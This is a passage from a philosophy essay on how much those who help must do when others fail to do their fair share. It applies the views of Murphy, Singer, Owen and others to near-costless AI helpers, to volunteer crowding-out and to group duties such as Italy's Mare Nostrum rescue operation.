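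Kugelberg and Stemplowska's other argument, which they credit to Victor Tadros, involves a super-rescuer. One of the ten adults standing by the pond saves all ten children with no detectable sacrifice. If each adult's duty was fixed at the start and doesn't depend on what the others do, the remaining nine still have a duty to save one child each, although no children are left to save. The natural response is that their duties have lapsed because nobody can now fulfil them, but this makes each person's duty depend partly on what others have left undone, which fixed shares were supposed to rule out.

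This is a good argument against anyone who thinks of a share as a fixed amount of work, but I doubt that it refutes Murphy. His compliance condition only sets an upper limit on sacrifice, so other people's generosity can reduce what a complier owes. Murphy can say that the nine adults should now do whatever else would do the most good, within the same limit. He still has to explain why other people's conduct may lower a duty but never raise it, which requires his claim that beneficence is a shared project with a fair division of responsibility.

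### Dividing the task again

Kugelberg and Stemplowska suggest keeping the duty shared but dividing it again each time someone defaults. If five of ten adults leave, each of the remaining five must save two of the ten children. If three more leave, the last two must save five each, and if one of those leaves, the other must save all ten. Each division is fair among those still willing to help. Nobody may do less than the others merely because someone else has offered to do more.

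Re-dividing the task also deals with shortfalls that arise in good faith. Hoesch, a philosopher who writes about refugees, notes that without common institutions, even willing states may set their own fair shares too low. If five states need to take in 30,000 refugees and each honestly estimates its share at 5,000, 5,000 people are left without a place. Under a fixed-share rule, each state could still believe it had done enough, but a new division would assign each state another 1,000 refugees.

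Owen and Hoesch disagree about how much slack those who comply must take up. Owen discusses five states, A to E, with identical capacities. Only A borders a failed state, and it does 12 units of the work of protecting refugees. B, C and D do 4 units each and refuse to do more. E does 6, which is its fair share. Owen thinks E must take over 3 units from A, so that each does 9. Miller thinks E has no duty of justice to take over any.

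Hoesch, as Owen reports his view, takes a middle position. E must accept refugees who reach its territory or borders, even beyond its fair share, unless it can transfer them to a safe country that has done less. This is because international law bans sending refugees back to danger. But E may refuse a transfer from A. It may also use its border policies to keep arrivals down to its fair share, as long as this doesn't force another state to carry a heavier burden than E does.

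Hoesch argues that a transfer from A to E would make those two states more equal but widen the gap between E and the three states that do least. Owen replies that it would still reduce inequality overall, and that each further refugee usually strains a country's services more than the last. If *x* units of work impose a burden of *x*²/2, the total burden falls from 114 to 105 when A passes 3 units to E. The total would be 90 if all five states did their share. Owen also objects that Hoesch's rule favours states that happen to be far from a failed state, since its neighbours can't easily stop people from arriving.

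Stemplowska returns to the example of water rescue, imagining a lake with ten zones and a rescuer responsible for each. On an uncharitable but possible reading, Hoesch's view would allow a rescuer who had saved one person to fence off their zone, even if they knew the other nine rescuers would save nobody. Similarly, an AI company that had given its fair share of free advice might keep answering existing users but close its service to new ones. The people it shut out might need help just as badly as those who had joined a day earlier.

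### Taking up part of the slack

Horton thinks the unfairness of taking up slack matters more as the extra sacrifice grows. An extra $20 was too little to excuse Jane from saving the second child, and $180 would not be a much better excuse. On this view, someone who complies must take up small amounts of slack in full but may refuse at some point as the total grows. Horton doesn't say where that point is, but it should come later when lives are at stake than when the need is minor.

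Another compromise would discount the burden. Kugelberg and Stemplowska mention a view, which Tadros identifies and criticises, that compliers may have to do more than their fair share, but not as much as they would if a natural cause had kept the others from helping. There are at least two ways to apply the discount. Compliers might have to make only half of the extra sacrifice. At the pond, the tenth adult would then owe $20 plus half of $180, or $110, which is enough for five rescues. She would be allowed to let the other five children drown after ruining only $100 worth of clothes, so this improves little on Murphy's view. Alternatively, compliers might have to take up all the slack until they reached a lower maximum, say $2,500 instead of $5,000. The tenth adult would then have to save every child, and the discount would matter only when the task was much bigger.

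### A formula for comparing the views

None of these philosophers uses the following formula, and it simplifies all of their views, but it makes them easier to compare:

*R* = the smaller of *M* and *F* + *λS*

Here *R* is the sacrifice morality requires of a complier, and *M* is the most it can require. *F* is the complier's fair share, *S* is the extra sacrifice needed to take up the complier's part of the slack, and *λ* (lambda) is the proportion of *S* the complier must accept. If *λ* is 0, the complier owes only *F*, and if it is 1, the complier owes *F* plus all of *S*, up to a total of *M*.

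Most of the disagreement is about *λ* and *M*. Murphy sets *λ* at 0. He has no *M* because he doesn't think a sacrifice can be too large in itself. Singer sets *λ* at 1. On the strong version of his principle, *M* is the point at which giving more would hurt the giver as much as it helped anyone else. Stemplowska, Owen, Cullity and Karnein also set *λ* at 1 when the need is dire, but their *M* is whatever sacrifice is reasonable. Hooker's rule is similar, and its *M* counts all of a person's sacrifices over time. For Hoesch, *λ* is 1 for people who have already arrived and 0 for those still on their way. For Horton, *λ* starts at 1 and falls as *S* grows.

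Figures in *The Life You Can Save* show how much these choices matter for a human donor. Singer estimates that $130 billion a year should be enough to raise almost everyone out of extreme poverty. There are at least a billion affluent people, so an equal share would be $130 each. Singer would ask the richest to give a larger percentage of their incomes, and Murphy's fair share would be higher if it covered needs beyond extreme poverty, but $130 is adequate for a simple comparison.

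If only one affluent person in ten gives, meeting the whole need would cost each giver $1,300, so *S* is $1,170. If only one in a hundred gives, it would cost each giver $13,000, and *S* is $12,870. The table uses limits invented for this example. It assumes that a reasonable maximum is $5,000 a year, that the donor could give $20,000 before reaching Singer's limit, that Horton's objection becomes decisive once the extra sacrifice reaches $2,000, and that the discounted view requires half the slack.

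| View | Donor owes if one in ten gives | Donor owes if one in a hundred gives |
|---|---|---|
| Fair share only (Murphy) | $130 | $130 |
| Half the slack, up to a reasonable maximum | $715 | $5,000 |
| Objection grows with the slack (Horton) | $1,300 | $2,130 |
| All the slack, up to a reasonable maximum (Owen) | $1,300 | $5,000 |
| All the slack, up to Singer's limit | $1,300 | $13,000 |

When one person in ten gives, Horton, Owen and Singer agree, because the slack is too small to reach any of their limits. When one in a hundred gives, the largest answer is a hundred times the smallest. The ten million donors would raise all $130 billion if they followed Singer, $50 billion if they followed Owen, and $1.3 billion if they followed Murphy. The half-slack view gives the same answer as Owen's in this case, because even half the slack exceeds the reasonable maximum.

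### The formula for a near-costless helper

Applying the formula to an AI helper extends these views beyond what their authors wrote. Suppose a million people urgently need one answer each, and ten equally able AI systems owe them aid. Each answer requires a sacrifice worth a hundredth of a cent, borne by the system if it has well-being to lose and otherwise by the company that runs it. A fair share is 100,000 answers, so *F* is $10. If nine of the systems give no answers, *S* is $90 for the one that complies. The other limits are the same as for the human donor.

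| View | Sacrifice required | People who get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fair share only (Murphy) | $10 | 100,000 |
| Half the slack, up to a reasonable maximum | $55 | 550,000 |
| Objection grows with the slack (Horton) | $100 | 1,000,000 |
| All the slack, up to a reasonable maximum (Owen) | $100 | 1,000,000 |
| All the slack, up to Singer's limit | $100 | 1,000,000 |

The dispute about where to set *M* no longer matters, because a total of $100 is far below every limit. Horton's worry about large unfair burdens doesn't apply either. Horton's, Owen's and Singer's views all require the system to answer everyone, even though nine-tenths of the helpers have done nothing. The discounted view requires this too if the discount is a lower maximum. Miller would still deny that anyone could enforce the extra answers as a matter of justice, but the humanitarian reasons for giving them would be very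 strong.

Only a fixed limit on the proportion of slack now leaves people without answers. Murphy's principle requires just $90 less sacrifice than Singer's, but that difference decides whether 900,000 people get help. If the sacrifice fell to zero, *F* and *S* would both be zero, so every value of *λ* would give the same result, and even Murphy's principle would require all million answers. The system would then be in the same position as the super-rescuer at the pond.

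How far the views converge depends on the total sacrifice, so they can disagree even when each answer costs little. Suppose ten companies together owed ten billion answers a year at a cent each. A fair share would cost each company $10 million, and if nine of them did nothing, taking up their slack would cost the tenth another $90 million. If $50 million were the most it could reasonably be morally required to spend, then on Owen's view it could stop after half of the answers, while on Singer's it might have to go on.

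## Whether a dependable rescuer makes others give less

Under most views on taking up the slack, an AI that can help with almost no sacrifice would have to help everyone whom others neglect. The extent of that duty depends on how much help others already fail to give. But more people may leave the work to a helper once they know it will cover for them.

### Cohen's argument from temptation

L. Jonathan Cohen defended fair shares partly for this reason. In a passage Finley quotes, he argues that if everyone knows that people who give must also cover for those who don't, someone who would rather keep their money can reason that "those with tenderer consciences than himself would make good the deficiency". If ten people owe $100 each, and one knows that the other nine would add $11.11 apiece, keeping the $100 seems to do very little harm.

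The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes free riding from a failure to produce a good at all. People can free-ride on aid only if someone gives it. A dependable rescuer therefore makes it possible for others to do nothing and still see the need met.

Cohen reasons about blame in the same way. Suppose people die of hunger after some of the affluent gave nothing and others gave a tithe. According to DiGiovanni, Cohen refuses to hold those who tithed even partly responsible, because a moral code that did so would weaken people's motivation to give anything. DiGiovanni thinks both groups could share the responsibility.

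This argument defends fair shares by their results, so it works only if a dependable rescuer does make others give less. DiGiovanni says Murphy is willing to admit that a public standard above the fair share might do more good, but still keeps his cap. Cohen's argument would favour the higher standard if that standard raised more aid.

DiGiovanni also points out that if covering for others discourages them so much that it does more harm than good, then giving more than one's share is wrong, although most people would call it generous. And a rule justified by its results seems to need an exception wherever breaking it would do more good. Secret giving may be one such case. A donor who secretly covers for others doesn't discourage them from giving, so Cohen's argument applies only to help that people can foresee.

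Act-consequentialists can take the same effects into account. Kugelberg and Stemplowska mention that discouraging non-compliance might have better results in the long run, although they set the possibility aside. Even the optimising principle could require an agent to refuse to do others' shares if that one refusal would lead enough of them to start contributing again.

### How large the effect would have to be

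A simple calculation shows how far giving must fall for Cohen's argument to work. Let *p* be the proportion of people who do their share when nobody has to do more. Let *q* be the lower proportion who do their share when they know that others will cover for them, and let *m* be the number of shares that each willing person can be required to take on. The fair-share rule meets a proportion *p* of the need. A rule that requires people to take up slack meets *qm* of it, or all of it if *qm* is 1 or more. So the slack-taking rule does worse only if *q* is less than *p*/*m*.

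Suppose 80 per cent of people would do their share under the fair-share rule, and each willing person could take on four shares under the second rule. The second rule would do worse only if fewer than 20 per cent remained willing. In the earlier example of extreme poverty, a fair share was $130 a year and a reasonable maximum was $5,000, or about 38 shares. If one affluent person in ten gave $130 under the fair-share rule, the second rule would raise less money only if fewer than one in 385 gave $5,000.

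The calculation leaves out the burden on those who still give, which is Murphy's concern. But Cohen's argument is about results, and his rule produces more aid only if the temptation to give less is very strong or willing people can do little more than their own share.

### What Finley and Ridge reply

Under Finley's distinction between requiring and predicting, people must still do their own share even if they can predict that others will cover for them. But they can know that and still be tempted to hold back. Finley concedes that he has nothing to say about Cohen's point if it is merely psychological. He refers instead to Michael Ridge's "Fairness and Non-Compliance", which argues against Cohen's claim about perverse incentives.

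Ridge's way of dividing the burden would also weaken the temptation. *Demands of Fairness* (Jenkins 2005) describes an example from a talk. Three friends promise to pay someone £9 for a service, planning to pay £3 each, but one then refuses to pay. Ridge thinks fairness requires the other two and the person they owe to share the loss equally, so the two friends pay £4 each and the person receives £8. Jenkins doesn't discuss incentives, but under this rule the defaulter can't say the outcome is the same without his money, because the person he owed gets £1 less.

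Finley objects that Ridge makes people who are owed help bear part of its cost. The objection is more serious when many people need help. In the earlier example of 100 helpers and 1,000 people who need $50 each, the shortfall is $25,000 if half the helpers default. If the 50 remaining helpers and the 1,000 people in need split the shortfall in equal dollar amounts, each loses about $24, so each person in need gets only about $26 of the $50 they should get.

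Ridge's rule divides sacrifices, though, and $24 is a much larger sacrifice for a destitute person than for a helper. If a dollar matters 100 times as much to the people in need as to the helpers, equal sacrifices would take about $417 more from each complier and only about $4 from each person in need. This protects the people in need much better, but it also restores most of the temptation to give less.

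A reader commenting on Jenkins's post suggests another solution. If the friends made a joint promise, the two willing friends should pay £4.50 each and then recover £3 from the third. Someone who expects to repay the money gains little by defaulting. But if only one defaulter in four has to pay, the bill would have to be four times the original share to remove the expected gain.

Incentives can also be a reason to make those who have done their fair share do more. Stemplowska (2019) notes in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share* that Owen appeals to perverse incentives when he argues that states which have done their share may sometimes be forced to take more refugees. A cap could create such incentives because a state that may stop at its fair share has a reason to argue that its share is small.

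### Whether generosity discourages or encourages

DiGiovanni calls Cohen's prediction an empirical question and suspects that the opposite is true. People who see others giving a great deal may give more themselves, provided that a further contribution would still make a difference. Singer encourages donors to make their gifts public for this reason. DiGiovanni cites evidence that Singer collected in *The Life You Can Save*, but admits that both his own conclusion about the best public standard and Cohen's argument are speculative.

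Research on shared tasks gives some support to DiGiovanni. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute only as long as others do. They respond to what other people give, whereas the person in Cohen's argument responds to how much need remains.

The same gift can therefore have opposite effects. Suppose five neighbours each give $100 to a local fund, and a newcomer gives $400. A neighbour who matches the average of what the others give would raise their gift to $160. But if the neighbours only want the fund to reach $500, they can cut their gifts to $20 each. Which effect is larger depends on how many people match others and how many give only to reach a target, and on whether they notice the gift or the need.

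*Being Good in a World of Need* raises the possibility that foreign aid makes local and national governments less responsive. It also discusses how the rest of a society could suffer when aid agencies hire its most qualified people. Both concerns are reasons to look for harm, but they don't show how much there is.

Governments won't necessarily meet a need that private donors leave unmet, either. Singer wrote that during the refugee crisis in Bengal, people generally neither gave large sums nor pressed their representatives for more government aid. Britain had given £14.75 million, more than most countries, but its share of the unrecoverable costs of developing Concorde already exceeded £275 million. We can't infer from this what governments would have done if private donors had been more generous.

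Comparing public grants with private donations can be misleading because a disaster tends to increase both. Suppose that after a flood a government gives $1 million and private donations rise by $200,000. Without the grant, donors might have given $500,000 more, so the grant may have reduced private giving even though donations rose. A better test would be to take two similar groups of donors, tell only one that a large donor will cover any shortfall, and compare what they give.

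### When the rescuer is an AI system

These arguments concern people and governments, so applying them to AI is a further inference. An AI helper may create the temptation Cohen describes without setting the kind of example DiGiovanni hopes for. Conditional cooperators have to judge their own fair contribution, and they can learn little about what a person with a job and two children should give from a system that loses nothing by answering a million questions. If the system leaves no need unmet, DiGiovanni's condition that a further contribution would still make a difference is also no longer met.

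Let *H* be the help people give before the AI system arrives, *A* the help the system gives, and *c* the human help that each unit of the system's help displaces. Total help is then *H* + (1 − *c*)*A*. Suppose volunteers answer 10,000 questions a week about benefits and medical forms, and an AI system starts answering another 8,000. The rates in the table are hypothetical.

| Human answers displaced by each AI answer | Answers from volunteers | Total answers |
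|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (small) | 9,200 | 17,200 |
| 0.5 (partial) | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| 1 (complete) | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.2 (more than complete) | 400 | 8,400 |

If crowding out is small, Cohen's argument gives the system almost no reason to hold back. If it is partial, people give less but total aid still rises. In the second row, volunteers answer 4,000 fewer questions, but 4,000 more people get an answer. Each AI answer therefore adds only half an answer to the total. If we ignore the effort volunteers save, an answer has to be worth more than twice what the system or its owner sacrifices to give it, which will usually be true of an answer that costs a cent.

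When crowding out is complete, no additional people get help, but the system saves volunteers 2,000 hours a week if each answer takes them 15 minutes. In Cohen's example, a defaulter's burden falls on somebody else who feels it just as much, but here most of the burden disappears because the system gives the same answers using very few resources.

How the volunteers use those hours then matters a great deal. Like the adults who stood by while the super-rescuer saved everyone in the pond, they have no duty to do what the system has already done. But they could still use the time they once spent explaining forms to visit someone who is housebound. If they still owe aid and do nothing, they are failing to do their share of what remains.

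The system reduces the total only in the last row. That could happen if volunteers became discouraged and quit, or if the organisation that trained them closed. But people can't withdraw more help than they already give, so a system that gives many times as much as they do now can't reduce the number of answers. If the system gave 50,000 answers a week and every volunteer stopped, the total would still rise from 10,000 to 50,000, and each AI answer would have displaced only a fifth of a human one.

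The AI system could still reduce the kinds of help that it can't give. Suppose the volunteers' 10,000 acts of help consist of 6,000 answers and 4,000 home visits. If they stop answering questions because the AI system does it better, the home visits continue. But if half of them decide they are no longer needed and quit, 2,000 visits disappear, and the AI system can't replace them.

Volunteers who have stopped answering may also be slow to return when the system fails. With partial crowding out, a week without the system would leave 6,000 answers, compared with the 10,000 that volunteers gave before it arrived. If the system worked in 95 per cent of weeks, the average would still be 13,600 answers a week, but that would not help someone who needs urgent advice while the system is down. A system that replaces volunteers therefore needs a better backup than one that only adds to their work.

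Volunteers might instead keep helping but take less care because they trust the AI system. Suppose a volunteer working alone makes a serious mistake in 2 per cent of answers, while the AI system makes one in 5 per cent of its drafts. If the volunteer checks the drafts, catching 80 per cent of the mistakes leaves an error rate of 1 per cent, but catching only 40 per cent leaves 3 per cent, which is worse than working alone. Counting answers would not reveal this, so a study of people who share work with AI would have to measure how many mistakes they catch as well as how much work they do.

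Capping the system's aid would be a poor way to bring volunteers back, because it would work only if people went without answers and volunteers noticed and stepped in. When a request can wait, the system could offer it to volunteers first and answer it the next day if none of them had. Someone with chest pain can't wait a day, so the system should tell them at once to call an ambulance, even if its reliability leads some volunteers to stop helping.

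## Groups that meet their duties of aid through AI systems

An AI system that is only a tool owes nothing, so the duty to give the aid it delivers must belong to someone else, often a group. A government might run a system that warns people about floods, or several charities might pay for one together. Whether such a group has done its part depends on whether groups can have duties at all and, if so, what they owe.

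### Which groups can have duties

In *Precis of Group Duties*, a summary of her 2019 book, Stephanie Collins thinks it could be literally true that a university ought to pay its casual workers more, but not that liberals ought to prevent de-platforming or that humankind ought to end the fossil fuel industry. She calls a university a collective, because its members share a procedure for making decisions that can take moral considerations into account. Liberals are a coalition, because they have a common goal but no such procedure. Humankind has neither, so it is a combination.

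Collins argues that an agent who fulfils a duty earns moral credit, which requires acting for the reasons that justify the act. She thinks this takes a decision, and that the only groups able to make one are collectives, which have a common way of deciding. But the claim that humankind has a duty still implies that individuals ought to act in response to one another with the goal in view, and sometimes to set up a body that can decide. On this account, a state, a company or an association can owe aid and use an AI system to give it. The world's AI companies can't owe aid as a group unless they have a common way of deciding, though each may have a duty to work with the others.

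Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, doubts that a group needs a decision-making procedure to have duties. He imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a swimmer in trouble, each coordinating only with those nearest. They never agree on a way to make decisions, but together they save the swimmer because the swimmer needs saving. Björnsson proposes that a group is obliged to do something when it is morally important and the group would ensure it if the members cared as much as morality can demand. This also explains why the passengers on a small ferry are obliged not to capsize it by all moving sideways at once, although none of them has to organise anything to prevent that.

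Anne Schwenkenbecher agrees with Collins that a group without a decision procedure has no duties of its own, but she thinks its members can hold a duty jointly. *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (2013) describes five passers-by who see a car crash. Two of them secure the road, one calls an ambulance, and two pull the driver out and give first aid. None could have saved the driver alone, so none had an individual duty to do so. The five held that duty together, roughly as two people perform a dance together, and each would have been to blame if they had all walked on. Schwenkenbecher denied there that all of humanity could have a joint duty to end poverty, because it can't act jointly. In her later *Structural Injustice and Massively Shared Obligations*, she is more optimistic about what large, scattered groups can do together.

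These philosophers don't discuss AI tools, but a tool can change which of their accounts applies. Schwenkenbecher (2021) argues in *Knowing When We Have Collective Moral Obligations* that people have a collective obligation only when they can deal with a problem together but not individually. Suppose it used to take five neighbours to wake a street before a flood, and one of them now owns a system that can phone every house. She can do it alone, so the five no longer have a collective obligation to warn the street. It would be odd, though, if the other four owed nothing towards the warnings just because she had bought the system, and what they owe her may differ from what they owe the street.

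### Why beneficence may belong to groups

Schroeder (2013) separates these two debts in *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence* with the example of a piano trio. Alice, Bob and Carol rehearse in David's house, and in return the trio agrees to paint it. Alice falls ill, and David comes home to find it two-thirds painted. Bob and Carol can't satisfy him by pointing out that each of them did a third. The trio has let David down, even though Alice may have let the trio down. Schroeder thinks that Cohen and Murphy miss this because they divide a group's duty into individual shares and leave nothing for the group to owe.

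Philosophers call beneficence an imperfect duty because it seems to leave people some choice about how much to give and to whom. Most people think you must ruin a $250 suit to save a drowning child but needn't send every spare $250 to Oxfam. It is hard to explain how a strict requirement can leave that choice. Schroeder answers that the requirement falls on a group and is perfectly strict for the group. For example, society must feed everyone who is starving. Individuals have some choice because society hasn't settled who does what.

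A group with a duty needs a plan, and a back-up plan in case some members don't do their part. Members must follow the group's plans if they are reasonable, but Schroeder thinks members should act as if there were no plans if they are hopeless or grossly unfair. When a group has no back-up plan, what a member owes depends on the plans it could reasonably adopt. Suppose Megan has saved one of two drowning children and Nick has walked away. The only plan that can work is for Megan to save the second child too, so she must. But when people give too little for famine relief, society could reward giving, raise taxes or ask willing donors for more. In that case, Megan owes only what every reasonable plan would require of her. Schroeder suspects that this is much more than most people in rich countries give, though far less than nearly all their income.

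The members' opinions do not always determine which plan the group has. Suppose three members agree that the group must do something, but one supports only rewards, another only taxes and the third only extra giving. A vote on each plan would reject all three by two to one, although everyone wants the group to adopt one of them. So the group has no plan until it goes through some process of choosing.

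Schroeder doesn't claim to have shown that groups have a duty of beneficence. If need alone creates the duty, as Singer believes, individuals have it too, and a milder group duty doesn't reduce it. Schroeder therefore suggests that a group's duty might come from its part in causing or failing to prevent hardship, or from an agreement to help, but this makes the proposal less useful against Singer.

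If Schroeder is right, the owner of an AI tool may owe more in an emergency than in ordinary times. If a flood will arrive tonight and only one country's system can warn everyone in its path, that country is in Megan's position, because no other plan would work. Over the next ten years, several countries could share the cost or build their own systems, so the first country need not pay for everyone indefinitely. But if people go without warnings because the countries never organise, even a country that has done its part belongs to a group that has failed. Schroeder thinks the members of such a group must press it to organise.

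### Italy's rescue programme

Finley's example of Italy and France draws on Mare Nostrum, an Italian rescue programme that ran from 18 October 2013 to 31 October 2014. Through it, Italy carried what many people regarded as the duty of a group of countries. Finley puts the number of people rescued at about 200,000. The Italian Navy (2014) gives a lower figure of more than 152,000 people assisted in the first year, including over 95,000 rescued by its ships.

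The European Union Institute for Security Studies' *Mare Europaeum* reports that the operation cost the Italian government €9 million a month, or about €108 million over twelve months. According to the European Commission's *Frontex Joint Operation 'Triton'* (2014), the EU contributed €1.8 million, less than 2 per cent of that sum.

After Italy asked for help, Commissioner Malmström acknowledged for the European Commission in August 2014 that Italy could not carry on alone, and called on all member states to contribute (*Statement by Commissioner Malmström after the meeting with Italian Interior Minister Alfano*, 2014). Angelino Alfano, the Italian minister, wanted to establish that the border was European and not Italian (ANSA, *Alfano will ask government to shut down Mare Nostrum*, 2014). The Commission said that Triton, a new operation under the EU border agency Frontex, would support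 Italy without replacing Italy's own obligations, particularly in search and rescue. Alfano's position treats the border as the group's responsibility, while the Commission's leaves much of the duty with Italy and asks the others to help.

Triton had a budget of €2.9 million a month, about a third of what Mare Nostrum cost. WiredGov's *Frontex Joint Operation 'Triton'* lists offers of staff or equipment from 21 member states, so Italy's partners were taking on more of the burden, but the overall rescue effort shrank. European Sources Online's *Statement* describes a mission focused on border control that would carry out rescues only if necessary and initially patrol within 30 nautical miles of the coast. Mare Nostrum had operated close to Libya. In May 2015, Frontex extended the patrols to 138 nautical miles south of Sicily and added ships and aircraft (Frontex 2015). Its director said that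 too many people had already died at sea that year. Nobody can say how many of them Mare Nostrum would have saved.

Collins would count the EU as a collective, since it has procedures for making decisions. But Malmström pointed out that it had no border guards, planes or ships of its own, so its members had to supply whatever it owed. An association of charities would be in the same position if it had promised to warn people about floods but only one of its members owned a warning system.

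### What a system can do for its owner

The member states could have a duty to the people in the Mediterranean boats to ensure they reached land alive, and a duty to Italy to share the cost. Some duties also require a person or group to show concern. Whether an AI system can meet a duty depends on which of these the duty requires: a result, a share of the cost, or concern.

A group can use a tool to bring about a result. If the trio hires painters and they do the job well, David has no reason to complain. Likewise, people in the path of a flood need to get out in time, and it makes no difference to them whether a civil servant or a computer detected the danger. A group also doesn't owe sacrifice for its own sake. Murphy limits how much helpers must give up but sees no value in the loss itself, so a state that warns everyone with a cheap system has done no less than one that spent much more.

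It is easy, however, to mistake a working system for the result. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, describe what a person is able to do or be as

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

Here *x* is the person's resources, *s* is the conditions of the society they live in, *c* is their own characteristics and *f* is the way they use those resources. A two-storey house is safe shelter for someone with strong legs, but may become unsafe as that person grows old. A flood warning adds information to *x*, but *s* and *c* affect whether the person can act on it.

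Suppose a state sets up a system to warn 10,000 people. A thousand have no phone, another thousand can't read the message, and 2,000 understand it but have no way to leave. The state can truthfully report that it delivered 9,000 warnings, but only 6,000 people can get to safety. The other 4,000 need sirens, translations or buses. The state has failed the first 2,000 even if it owed them only a warning, and all 4,000 if it owed them safety.

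At sea, too, finding people was not enough to save them. The Italian Navy used radar, drones and infrared cameras in its Mare Nostrum rescue operation, but it also deployed ships and 700 to 1,000 personnel. An AI system that spotted boats sooner might have helped the ships arrive in time, but it could not have pulled anyone out of the water.

An AI tool has nothing of its own to give up, so only whoever pays for it can bear a share of the burden of aid. If a system burdens nobody, there is no burden to divide, as with the super-rescuer at the pond.

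Concern is harder to delegate. If you owe a friend a visit after their mother's death, sending a chatbot isn't enough. Strangers have less reason to care about the attitude behind the aid they receive, but on Collins's view that attitude affects whether the group has fulfilled its duty. She imagines jerking out a hand, without deciding to, and stopping a friend from stepping in front of a bus. The movement does what duty requires but doesn't fulfil a duty. A company that built a weather app to sell advertising might save flood victims in much the same way, without having thought about them.

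That makes no difference to the people who escape on the night of the flood, but it could matter the following year. Björnsson describes caring about something as being disposed to notice what affects it and to work to make it go better. If nobody at the company cares whether people escape, nobody may notice that the warnings have stopped reaching one valley. A group can leave the warnings to a system, but people in the group still have to check that the warnings arrive and that those who receive them can act on them.

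### Who pays and who is owed

Imagine ten equally rich countries that together owe flood protection to people along a river in a much poorer country. One of them, country A, pays the full cost of $20 million a year, and the other nine pay nothing. Of that, $5 million goes to an AI system that forecasts floods and sends messages, and the rest pays for local staff, sirens and buses. When the river floods, everyone gets out in time.

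The people along the river have received what the ten countries owed them. They may still have a complaint against the other nine countries, since Finley thinks an idle rescuer wrongs a child even if someone else saves the child. Schroeder's example of the trio suggests that they don't. If Bob and Carol had painted Alice's third of the house, David would have had everything the trio owed him, and only Bob and Carol could have complained about Alice. Either way, A has a complaint, because it has paid $18 million more than its fair share of $2 million.

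How much the nine owe A depends on what counts as the cost of the aid. A might have needed part of the forecasting system for its own farmers. It might also have spent more than the job required.

| What A's $20 million bought | Cost to be shared | Each country's share | What the other nine owe A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the aid required | $20 million | $2 million | $18 million |
| Aid, plus $4 million of forecasting A would have bought anyway | $16 million | $1.6 million | $14.4 million |
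| Aid that would have been just as good for $10 million | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million |

The second row seems right because A would have spent that $4 million even if nobody else needed help. The third is more doubtful. If the nine ignored a chance to help choose the system, they have little reason to complain about the price. If A chose the expensive system without asking them, perhaps because a domestic company makes it, A should pay the excess.

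The same method gives a rough estimate of what Italy could have asked the other member states to pay. If Italy's fair share of the €108 million was 12 per cent, or about €13 million, the others owed the remaining €95 million, more than fifty times what the EU contributed. They could have argued for paying less, because Italy also had its own reasons for the operation, which was meant to catch people smugglers as well as save lives.

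Whether A may force the others to pay is a separate question. In *What Collective Obligations Mean for Individual Agents* (2021), Schwenkenbecher allows that people under a collective obligation may sometimes force others to comply. On Collins's account, forming a body that could make decisions would help the ten countries. They could then agree in advance who pays and what happens if someone refuses, so A would not have to negotiate with the other nine after every flood.

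People along the river also have an interest in this, because their protection now depends on one country's willingness to pay more than its share. Italy ended its operation once its partners agreed to contribute to a smaller one, and country A could switch off its system in an afternoon.

### Counting each contribution once

If the AI system is a tool, it must not be counted alongside its owner as owing aid. Counting ten countries and their ten systems as twenty helpers would halve each country's share and leave half the cost unpaid, just as counting idle copies as helpers left most needs unmet.

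A country can make a similar mistake by counting the same aid twice. Suppose its share is to protect 1,000 villages and its AI system protects 500. If the country credits those 500 to the system and again to itself for running the system, it will seem to have done its share, even though 500 villages still have no protection.

Larger projects offer more opportunities for double counting. A developer, a government and a charity might each report that they had warned the same million people. All three may have been necessary, but together they warned only one million people. Adding up what each of them gave up avoids the problem. Suppose the developer spends $6 million to supply a year's forecasts and sells them for $5 million, of which the government pays $4 million and the charity pays $1 million. The developer contributes its $1 million loss, so the three contributions total $6 million. If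 the developer had charged $7 million and made a profit, it would have done useful work but given no aid, like a shop that sells blankets to a relief agency, and the buyers would have given the whole $7 million.

Money can also count twice when one group belongs to another. Schroeder notes that groups may have duties as members of larger groups, and a country's aid comes from its citizens. If a million taxpayers fund their country's $2 million share equally, each gives $2. A taxpayer who owes $130 a year in aid can reasonably subtract that $2 and give the other $128 elsewhere. But when the country reports how much aid it and its citizens have given altogether, it can't add the $2 million to a total that already includes each taxpayer's $2.
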